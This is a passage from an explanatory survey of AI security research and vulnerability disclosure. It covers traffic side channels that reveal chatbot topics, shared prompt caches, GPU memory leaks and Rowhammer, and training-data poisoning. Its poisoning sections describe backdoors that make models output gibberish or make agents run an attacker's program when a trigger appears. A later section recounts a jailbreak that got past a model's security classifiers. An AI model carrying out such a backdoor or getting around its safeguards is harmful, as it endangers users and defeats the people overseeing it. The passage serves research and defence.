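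They also used a lenient test for the topic. A guess passed if its similarity in meaning to the real answer, measured automatically on a scale from −1 to 1, was above 0.5. One guess that passed said that certain foods help with "weight loss and inflammation", although the real answer said "mental focus and productivity". Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy varied immensely with other prompts and models. It also pointed out that an eavesdropper cannot check which guesses are right.

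Real traffic was somewhat harder to read than the test data. At night, the researchers inferred the topic of the first sentence for 38% of ChatGPT's answers in a browser and 41% of Microsoft Copilot's. By day, when the services more often sent several tokens together, the rates fell to 36% and 30%. OpenAI's API sent tokens in pairs, which reduced the rate to 18%. An eavesdropper may still need only the first sentence. For example, the researchers perfectly recovered one that introduced a list of symptoms of depression in young adults.

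### Six weeks' notice and a simple repair

Weiss and colleagues reported the problem to the vendors on February 1, 2024, at about the time they submitted the paper to USENIX Security. Most vendors acknowledged the problem and fixed it within a month, and the researchers checked some of the fixes for them. OpenAI, Cloudflare and Quora paid bounties. The researchers went public on March 14, 42 days after the report. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic had not answered repeated messages by then, though some of them may have fixed the problem without replying.

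Cloudflare fixed the leak by adding a field called "p" to each message and filling it with random text. The text varies in length, from 2 to 37 characters in Cloudflare's published examples, so the size of a packet no longer reveals the length of the token. Customers' programs ignore the extra field, so customers did not have to rewrite any code.

Cloudflare also added padding to its AI Gateway, a relay that customers can place between themselves and other companies' models. The padding gave customers some protection even if their model provider had done nothing. It covers only the traffic between the relay and the customer, which is where someone on the customer's Wi-Fi would eavesdrop.

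Weiss and colleagues had suggested two other fixes. A provider can send tokens in groups, which makes the text appear in bursts, or send the complete answer at once, which removes the token-by-token pattern but gives up streaming.

### Whisper Leak

A year later, the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) found in *Whisper Leak* that an eavesdropper could learn a conversation's topic without reconstructing any text. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question asking whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, and recorded the size and timing of the encrypted packets that came back. Then they trained classifiers to recognise the topic from these recordings and tested them on 20 versions held out of training.

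The researchers scored the classifiers on precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall, the share of conversations about the topic that were flagged. Their summary score combines the two, and a perfect classifier gets 100%. In the results table, the classifiers score 98% or more on 13 of the 28 models, although the paper's text gives the number above 98% as 17. Amazon's Nova Lite leaked the least, with a score of 71%.

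OpenAI was one of the vendors that fixed the token-length leak in 2024, but an attack using only packet sizes later scored 98.6% on its GPT-4o mini. The fix had either missed the API or left too much information in the packet sizes.

The most alarming result concerns an eavesdropper looking for one conversation among 10,000 others. If the classifier has recall *r* and wrongly flags a share *f* of unrelated conversations, then

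precision = *r* / (*r* + 10,000 × *f*)

McDonald and Bar Or project that, for 17 of the models, an eavesdropper could catch up to 20% of the conversations about money laundering with 100% precision. This requires *f* to be practically zero, and their test was probably too small to show that. For several models, precision drops straight from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to catch half of the conversations. A single false alarm among 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the 11,716, would cause this drop, since 0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000/2,343) ≈ 10.5%.

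If the test did contain about 2,343 unrelated questions, a classifier that raised no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.13%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would raise about 13 false alarms in 10,000 conversations, and its precision would be only 4% at 50% recall. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise a conservative reading. They have strong evidence that traffic reveals the topic, but much weaker evidence that a government could pick out one conversation in 10,000 without also flagging unrelated ones.

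An eavesdropper could do better with more training data, or by watching the same person over many conversations. In an interview on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (*Whisper Leak*, 2025), Bar Or said an eavesdropper could also record encrypted traffic now and train a classifier on it later. Padding protects only the traffic sent after a provider adds it. However, the eavesdropper would need a separate classifier for each model, and McDonald said collecting the data for one provider took about a week on a rented machine.

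### Which providers acted, and what it cost them

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. They write that they contacted 28 providers, but the 28 models in their table came from only 11 hosts. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for the models on its Azure cloud. xAI handled this report better than it handled Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, perhaps because a leak in network traffic is much closer to the conventional vulnerabilities its bounty covered.

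The researchers published in November, about five months after the first reports. In its announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft praised an "industry-wide response" and listed the four companies that had added protection. But the researchers' paper reports that some providers declined to fix the problem, and that several never replied despite repeated attempts to reach them.

The paper does not identify these providers. Particle News' *Microsoft Details Whisper Leak That Reveals AI Chat Topics*, a news aggregator's summary, says, citing Microsoft's researchers, that Anthropic, Amazon's cloud, Google and DeepSeek had not rolled out fixes. If the list is right, some of these companies had stronger reasons to act than others. The attack scored 71–78% on Amazon's own models and 82–84% on Google's, perhaps partly because Google already sent tokens in large groups. It scored 91% on Anthropic's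 Claude 3 Haiku, which also grouped tokens. It scored 98% and 99% on the two models hosted by DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's inaction would be the hardest to defend.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was unusually hard to protect:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly larger messages |
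| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in bursts |
| Dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Grouping tokens worked much better for most of the other models tested. But the attack still scored 99% on models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which sent about four tokens at a time, so a provider has to test the defence on its own service.

Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, although a score of 92.9% seems high for that. The same Azure model scored 93.4% without padding in the main experiment, yet its projected precision was only 2.3% for an eavesdropper who wanted to catch a tenth of the conversations. That reassuring 2.3% is no more reliable than the alarming projection, because by the formula above a single false alarm makes the difference between 2.3% and 100%.

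On The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Bar Or said that padding costs providers money, while McDonald called it extremely cheap. Both can be right, because a few dozen bytes per token are trivial for one answer but add up over billions. McDonald recommended combining padding with sending tokens in groups of ten. He thought users would not notice the grouping because models now write so fast.

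Padding alone does not hide timing. Many providers speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Predictable text then arrives in bigger bursts. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) reprints the abstract of a study that used this pattern to tell which of 50 prompts a user had sent. With the model set to vary its answers considerably, the researchers identified the correct prompt between 24% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the type of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for guessing. They too proposed combining padding with grouping.

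### Prompt caches shared between customers

Providers also save time by caching prompts. A model has to process the whole prompt before it can answer, and the provider can store the results. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the model skips the shared part and starts answering sooner. When all customers share one cache, a fast answer can reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

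Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for this in September and October 2024. They used two accounts, one playing the victim and the other the attacker:

1. The victim's account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times in case the provider spreads requests over several servers.
2. The attacker's account sends a prompt that shares the first 95% of those letters, and the researchers measure the time until the first token arrives.
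3. For comparison, they time a fresh prompt that nobody has sent before.
4. They collect 250 timings of each kind, in random order.

Random letters make an accidental match practically impossible. If the provider has no shared cache, the two sets of timings should look alike. Gu and colleagues compared them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of answers that start within time *t*. The test looks for the moment at which the possibly cached prompts are furthest ahead:

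*D* = the largest value of *F*_cached(*t*) − *F*_fresh(*t*)

The researchers reported caching only if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 timings of each kind, the gap had to reach nearly 30 percentage points. One test cost less than $10. The difference is often easy to see without statistics. When the researchers sent the same prompt 25 times in a row to OpenAI's embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search, six answers took less than 0.04 seconds and the other 19 took at least 0.076 seconds.

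Eight of the 17 providers cached prompts in a way that the test could detect. Seven shared a cache among all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI (only for its embedding model), Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared a cache only within one customer's organisation, as the companies' documentation stated, and Gu and colleagues did not count this as a vulnerability. A negative result does not rule out caching. DeepSeek openly cached prompts, but the test detected no difference in its response times.

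The leak is narrower than the one in network traffic. For example, an attacker who already had a draft contract could check whether another customer had recently submitted a long prompt that began with the same text, but would not learn which customer. Gu and colleagues could not extract unknown prompts piece by piece, because a single wrong guess breaks the match and every check puts the attacker's own guess into the cache, which spoils the next measurement. They also found that detection was no better than chance for very short prompts.

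The researchers notified the eight providers in October 2024 and promised to wait at least 60 days before publishing. By the time the paper came out in February 2025, at least five had made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI had fixed its embedding model.

Unlike padding, a separate cache for each customer completely removes the cause of the privacy leak. It also keeps most of the benefit of caching, because different customers rarely send long prompts with the same beginning. But it does not protect the provider's own secrets. Gu and colleagues inferred from the cache's behavior that OpenAI's embedding model reads text in one direction only, a design detail the company had not published. Customers could still discover this with their own prompts. To prevent that, a provider would have to turn caching off or delay the fast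 answers. Delaying them would still save computing, but customers would no longer get faster answers.

### Memory left behind on graphics processors

Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and several programs or customers may share one. Each GPU has small areas of fast working memory, called local memory. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), by researchers at the security firm Trail of Bits, showed that many GPUs did not clear this memory between programs. In the researchers' tests, one program wrote known values into local memory, and a second program could read them when it should not have had access. The researchers also used the flaw to listen in on another user's chatbot. On one AMD card, a single answer from a small language model exposed about 181 megabytes of data.

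Here the finders could not simply report to the company that ran the chatbot, because the flaw was in chips and drivers from several makers. They took it to CERT/CC in September 2023, and the centre coordinated the disclosure with seven GPU makers until publication on January 16, 2024. NVIDIA, Intel and Arm did not have the flaw. Academics had found similar leaks in NVIDIA's GPUs years before, which may be why its newer ones were safe. AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did have it, and they responded differently:

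- Apple had fixed its newest processors, the M3 and A17, but a laptop with the older M2 was still vulnerable at publication.
- Qualcomm had released new firmware for some of its chips.
- Imagination, which licenses its designs to other chip makers, had put a fix into the driver software that it supplied to them in December 2023.
- AMD announced a mode, planned for March 2024, that would clear local memory and stop programs from running side by side. Administrators would have to switch it on, presumably because it makes a shared GPU slower.

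After four months of coordination, a phone owner might still have been waiting for the phone's manufacturer to pass on Qualcomm's or Imagination's fix. A company with AMD cards had to decide whether the security was worth the lost speed.

### Flipping bits in a GPU's memory

Rowhammer is a weakness in the physical design of memory chips. If a program reads one row of memory cells often enough, the electrical disturbance can change bits in neighboring rows, even if those rows hold someone else's data. Researchers had known about it in ordinary computer memory for over a decade when *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated it on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out.

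Changing one bit can ruin a model. In the 16-bit format that many models use for their weights, flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768. The researchers cut the accuracy of image classifiers from about 80% to below 1% by flipping this bit. The attack is sabotage rather than a side channel, because it damages the model instead of reading information.

The researchers told NVIDIA in January 2025, and that July the company advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). ECC stores extra check bits that let the memory repair a single wrong bit in a block and usually detect two. NVIDIA could recommend it at once because the feature already existed, but customers who turned it on gave up some speed and memory. On the A6000, ECC slowed models by up to 10% and took up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes.

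Two papers from 2026 make this advice look less adequate. *GPUBreach* describes how an attacker can use Rowhammer to corrupt the tables that record which parts of a GPU's memory belong to which program. The attacker can then read and change other programs' data, and may also be able to take over the whole computer through the GPU's driver. A cloud company could avoid the leak in *LeftoverLocals* by giving each customer a separate GPU, but this would not fully protect against the attack in *GPUBreach*, because the takeover can also work on a machine with a single customer.

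*GPUThor* (2026) attacks ECC itself. The attack produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier GPU attacks, and the paper concludes that ECC is not a secure defence. The increase matters because ECC fails when several flips hit the same block. If flips landed independently at random, this increase would make three flips in one block about 13 trillion times as common (23,500³). Real flips are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how ECC can stop a few errors and still fail against many. ECC still makes the attack harder, and owners of these GPUs have little reason to turn it off.

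### Who has to act

OpenAI could close the logprob leak in its own API without anyone's help. Providers can also fix leaks from their own traffic and caches, but each has to do so separately. A provider that does nothing mainly endangers its own customers, who can switch to another service, turn off streaming or use a relay. Researchers can therefore reasonably publish once the willing providers have fixed their services, as the Whisper Leak team did, instead of waiting for the slowest.

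Finding all these providers and following up with them takes a lot of work. Microsoft's security response centre, which regularly deals with other vendors, helped McDonald and Bar Or. Weiss and colleagues, at a university, spent six weeks writing to four companies that never answered. CERT/CC could have helped Weiss's team, but its help is more valuable for chips, where the finder may not know which devices and clouds contain the faulty part.

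The provider that customers deal with often cannot fix a GPU flaw itself. The chip maker has to supply a driver, firmware or a setting, and then device makers and cloud companies have to install it or turn it on. Attackers can learn about the flaw in all of these machines as soon as it is published, while the fixes arrive at different times. The company responsible for the last step may also gain little from taking it. A cloud company that turns on ECC has less memory to rent out, and someone who uses a chatbot through an API cannot see which GPU produced the answer or how the operator configured it.

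## Weaknesses in training data and training methods

Many weaknesses in training data have no single owner who can supply a fix, as a manufacturer can for a flaw in a GPU. For example, a photograph in an image model's training set may be hosted on a florist's website, appear in a list that volunteers compiled, and reach the developer through a free download program that somebody else maintains. None of these people could fix the weakness alone. Researchers who find one have to work out whom to tell, and sometimes they write the fix themselves.

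### Pictures that change after somebody lists them

By 2023 academics had written hundreds of papers on data poisoning, but in most of them they assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could do this in practice.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, without the images themselves. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses. Its images would fill several hundred terabytes, and maintainers of such lists often have privacy or copyright reasons not to distribute the images. Anyone who trains on the dataset downloads them from the original sites, possibly years after the maintainers made the list. If a site's owner has let the domain name expire by then, a stranger can buy it and put a different image at the old address,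 which the dataset still pairs with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the maintainers and later downloaders see different content.

They checked the domains in ten datasets and looked up what the expired ones would cost. In 2023, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of each dataset, which for LAION-400M means about 41,000 pictures. These are their figures for four of the ten, and for OBELISC, which came out after the first version of their paper:

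| Dataset | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 | Checksums for the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | At least 0.32% | Before the report |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | At least 0.08% | Added after the report |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% | Added after the report |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | At least 0.10% | A weaker kind only |
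| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | 0.09% | At least 0.01% | None |

Such small shares can be enough to change how a model behaves. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of it, and trained a model on it. The model then mislabelled a picture of their choice in 60% of the trials. They allowed a budget of $1,000 for this test because an attacker would need pictures whose captions suited the purpose.

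To find out whether people still downloaded the old lists, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their servers answered every image request with a "not found" error, so nobody received altered data. They also searched CC3M and LAION-400M for signs of earlier attacks and found none. The closest match was a domain whose new owner returned an advertisement in place of every image.

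Wikipedia has a related weakness. Developers train on the complete copies that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, not on the live site. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but if it appears just before the copying program reaches the article, the copy keeps it permanently. An attacker can time an edit this way because the program's schedule is predictable. Carlini and colleagues estimated from records of past edits, without making any themselves, that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles, although Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried to edit so many.

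### Reports to ten maintainers

Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets and recommended publishing a SHA-256 checksum for each picture. Anyone who downloads a picture can then compute its checksum and discard the picture if it doesn't match the published one. Six datasets added checksums: CC3M, its larger successor CC12M, and four from LAION.

Publishing checksums does not ensure that people use them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had checksums, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. They therefore added a checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged, and hosted backup checksums themselves. In the curl case, too, the person who reported the bug wrote the patch, but curl's maintainers could then release it to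 everyone as the new version. Here, the dataset maintainers, the download program's developers and its users all had to act.

The report also had little influence on people who had not received it. Three large datasets released after the paper, including OBELISC, had no checksums.

Maintainers also have to compute the checksums early. If they compute them later by downloading everything again, they may certify a planted picture as the original. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000.

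Before the paper came out, Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, about the timing problem, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged it. Carlini's team suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day so that trusted editors' corrections could be added. They estimated that editors would undo 50% of vandalism within five minutes and about 90% within a day. The paper does not say whether Wikipedia adopted either idea.

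### What a checksum throws away

A checksum changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. Comparing checksums therefore stops an attacker from substituting a picture, but it also rejects changes made by the site's owner, such as cropping the picture, compressing it or replacing it with a sharper version.

Carlini and colleagues had the original CC3M files from 2018, so they could measure how many pictures a checksum check would discard. Of the 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original checksums, so enforcing the check would discard the other 1.8 million. If an attacker controlled 0.01% of the pictures still online, or 290 of them, the check would discard more than 6,000 harmless pictures for each planted one.

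Newer datasets have the same problem, because pictures change quickly. The researchers found that 175 million pictures in LAION-400M, about 43%, had changed at least slightly between November 2021 and April 2022. They used a model to measure similarity instead of comparing checksums, so more pictures may fail a checksum test.

COYO-700M uses perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when a picture is only resized or compressed. These hashes keep more of the data but give little protection, because an attacker can design a harmful picture to match the expected hash.

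A developer could also reject a changed picture only if its domain has changed hands. In CC3M this would exclude very little data, since the researchers' search for past attacks flagged only three domains among those with more than ten pictures. But it would miss an attacker who breaks into a site without buying it, and ownership records can be misleading. Two of the three flagged domains still belonged to their original owners, whose registrations had lapsed.

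None of this works for the general web text that language models train on. A checksum can show that a page has not changed since a crawler copied it, but nobody knows whether the page was trustworthy then.

### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) presents evidence that the number of samples needed to poison a language model stays nearly constant as the model and its training data grow. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of writing for a large model. The team, mostly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The amount of training text increased in proportion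 to model size, up to 260 billion tokens for the largest models.

The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text to try to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. The model was meant to produce gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough in models of every size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

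The result covers only a narrow behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy to measure. Users notice gibberish at once, and it does less damage than a model that secretly follows an attacker's instructions. The team found a similar pattern when they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, though further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant.

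There was no patch to wait for under an embargo, so the team had to decide whether publishing would help attackers more than defenders. Souly and colleagues argued that they had not demonstrated a complete attack and that the basic method was already in the literature. They did not release their code or data. Anthropic added that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because attackers have to choose their poisoned documents before developers inspect the data and the trained model.

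This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because the study shows that a developer might have to find as few as 250 poisoned documents in a whole training set. Anthropic argues more convincingly that attackers' main difficulty was already getting any page of theirs into a training set, so learning how few they need does not help them much.

Fine-tuning services have a similar weakness, since customers supply the training examples and can use them to weaken a model's safeguards or plant hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. Their paper records no response from OpenAI. The researchers who extracted memorised text through fine-tuning did have OpenAI's cooperation, but they saw no easy patch. A private report about a fine-tuning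 service at least has an obvious recipient, because a single company receives all the training files and can screen them.

### Limits found in 2026

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which Rando and Carlini worked on after the 250-document study, tested whether poisoned training data could make an agent download and run an attacker's program whenever it met a trigger. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the finished agents never did so. The attack worked more often when poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 million tokens. After all the later training on clean data, a 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts when the trigger was ordinary-looking text, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters.

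Their results also leave some doubt about whether complex behaviour depends only on the number of documents. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, a 1.7-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 20.8% of prompts, but a 4-billion-parameter agent trained on 2.5 times as much text did so on 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single run, and such runs vary a lot. At the 0.1% rate, three runs of the larger model with the same settings ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. Hu and colleagues released their code, although the behaviour they studied is far more dangerous than gibberish.

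In fine-tuning, the evidence that attacks need a fixed number of poisoned examples is stronger. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a hidden action in a 4-billion-parameter model. Attempts with fewer than 750 poisoned examples always failed, even when those examples made up almost half the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number needed may therefore be roughly constant for one behaviour but much higher for another. By contrast, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that a model's overall quality declines with the share of corrupted text.

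The attacker's other problem is getting the documents into the data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for public comments on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. They then simulated the next steps without posting anything. The program that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the quality filters:

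0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to post about 190,000 poisoned pages to get 250 into the data, which is laborious but possible with automated posting. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish-type poison but left about two-thirds of planted false claims recognisable.

Some people now poison data openly, as a protest or to keep crawlers away. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three poisoning tools and found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and one page in FineWeb, a published training dataset. One tool produces faulty computer code, and 93.6% of it passed a public filtering process, almost the same rate as for real code. The 564 documents are not a backdoor, because nobody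 designed them to teach a model one hidden behaviour, and the paper did not show that they had damaged any deployed model. But they show that planted text reaches training data outside the laboratory, which Carlini and colleagues had found no sign of in 2023. The people behind these tools want to cause problems for developers, so developers cannot expect them to report the poisoning privately.

### How an audit disproves a privacy guarantee

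Even with clean data, a training method can contain errors that go unnoticed because the finished model works normally. Some developers who train on sensitive records use differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that leaving out any one record would hardly change the result. The training program limits how much each example can influence the model, then adds random noise to hide the remaining influence. A number called ε (epsilon) measures how much can still leak, so a smaller ε means more privacy. A second number, δ (delta), allows for a tiny chance that the guarantee fails.

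Outsiders can test this guarantee. Suppose somebody examines a finished model and guesses whether a certain example was in its training data. Whatever method they use,

(true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate ≤ e^ε

The true-positive rate is how often the guess is yes for models trained on the example, and the false-positive rate is how often it is yes for models that were not. A guessing method that reliably exceeds the limit disproves the guarantee.

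In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues applied this test to Backpropagation Clipping. Stevens and colleagues had published that method with its code, reporting 98.9% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001. Since e^0.21 is about 1.23, correct yes answers should have been at most about 1.23 times as common as false ones.

Tramèr and colleagues mislabeled one picture of a digit, then trained 100,000 models with the picture in the data and 100,000 without it. They guessed that a model had been trained on the picture whenever its error on the picture was below a set threshold. They made this guess for 4,922 of the models trained with the picture and 174 of those trained without it. With 174 false positives, the claimed privacy guarantee would have allowed only about 216 true positives. Even after a very generous allowance for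 chance, ε had to be above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value. Training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

They then found the cause in the code. The program averaged 4,096 examples at a time, which divided each example's influence by 4,096, and only then applied the limit. The programmers had calculated the noise as if the limit came before the averaging, so they divided by 4,096 a second time and added far too little noise.

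The method's authors acknowledged the error and were increasing the noise when the audit came out. The correction made the models considerably less accurate, which removed much of the method's appeal. It also could not protect models already trained with the faulty code, because the noise has to be added during training. Anyone using the code for sensitive data had good reason to want the news immediately, since they could stop using it that day.

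Tramèr and colleagues needed no company's permission for any of this, and they said the public code had made the audit much easier. They knew of two very similar mistakes in other privacy code. One team had corrected its mistake before publication, but the other mistake, in the TensorFlow Privacy library, was still under discussion.

An audit can disprove a privacy guarantee but cannot confirm one, because a failure to find a leak may only mean that the auditor chose the wrong example or a poor way of guessing. Researchers have since developed audits that need only one training run, which makes them practical for larger models. But *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) explains that these audits can underestimate the leak. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposes looking inside the program as well, because testing only inputs and outputs is a poor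 way to check software that chains many steps.

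## The Fable 5 jailbreak report, June 2026

Anyone could check Tramèr and colleagues' privacy audit because its code was public, but very few people have read the report that led the US government to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after the model's release. The government used export controls, which limit the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, it had never before used them to halt access to a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

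### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, came with safety classifiers that block potentially harmful security requests.

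Testers had already found these safeguards strong but not perfect. SC Media reported that about 100,000 attempts in a public bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak but two that worked for specific tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

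On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got Fable 5 to produce information that its safeguards should have blocked. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. A Politico source cited by Nolan said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

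An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter contained no specific details of the threat. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

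The government relaxed the order in late June, letting Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, almost 19 days after the shutdown.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, so the government will probably hear about serious jailbreaks that researchers report to Anthropic.

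### Three accounts of the finding

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she disagrees with the administration on almost every point and goes further than Anthropic does.

| | Administration | Anthropic | Moussouris |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Amazon found | A jailbreak that threatened national security | A narrow jailbreak that gave access to routine defensive work | Legitimate defensive use, not a bypass |
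| What should have happened | Anthropic should have fixed it or withdrawn the model | The model should have stayed online | Nothing, because a fix would weaken the model for defenders |
| What each has published | Statements | Results of the same tasks on other models | A summary of the report |

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, gave the administration's version of events on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak. According to Sacks, officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks accused the company of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", as quoted by The Hacker News.

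Anthropic had said on the night of the shutdown that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It argued that if this were enough to recall a model, no developer could release a new one, because every safeguard in use has such weaknesses. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites some theoretical support for this, a proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

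Sacks's claim and Anthropic's are compatible. Anthropic did keep Fable 5 online after officials asked it to stop, because it thought the finding was minor. The two sides' accounts conflict on how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, while the Anthropic source described a sudden call at 1 p.m. If the company had only 90 minutes, it could not have trained and tested a new classifier, so its only choice was whether to switch the models off.

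Anthropic later tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the report. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model in the comparison could do that too, including the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had not mentioned the exploit code in its June 12 statement. Moussouris describes test scripts rather than exploit code, but they may be the same thing, because a script that tests whether a vulnerability has been fixed has to try to exploit it.

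These results are good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers little, but weaker evidence about the technique. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers used vulnerabilities that were already public and others that they had planted. If weaker models can find those, the vulnerabilities were easy to find. The more important question is whether the same technique would let an attacker use Fable 5 to find difficult vulnerabilities that the other models would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in the report.

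Moussouris co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She argues that defenders need the help that Fable 5 gave. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that an attacker could use the same help to find vulnerabilities. Both are right, and they differ mainly over which point matters more. Fable 5 had refused this work when the researchers asked for it directly, so the finding was a jailbreak in the usual sense, even if Anthropic would have lost little by allowing the work.

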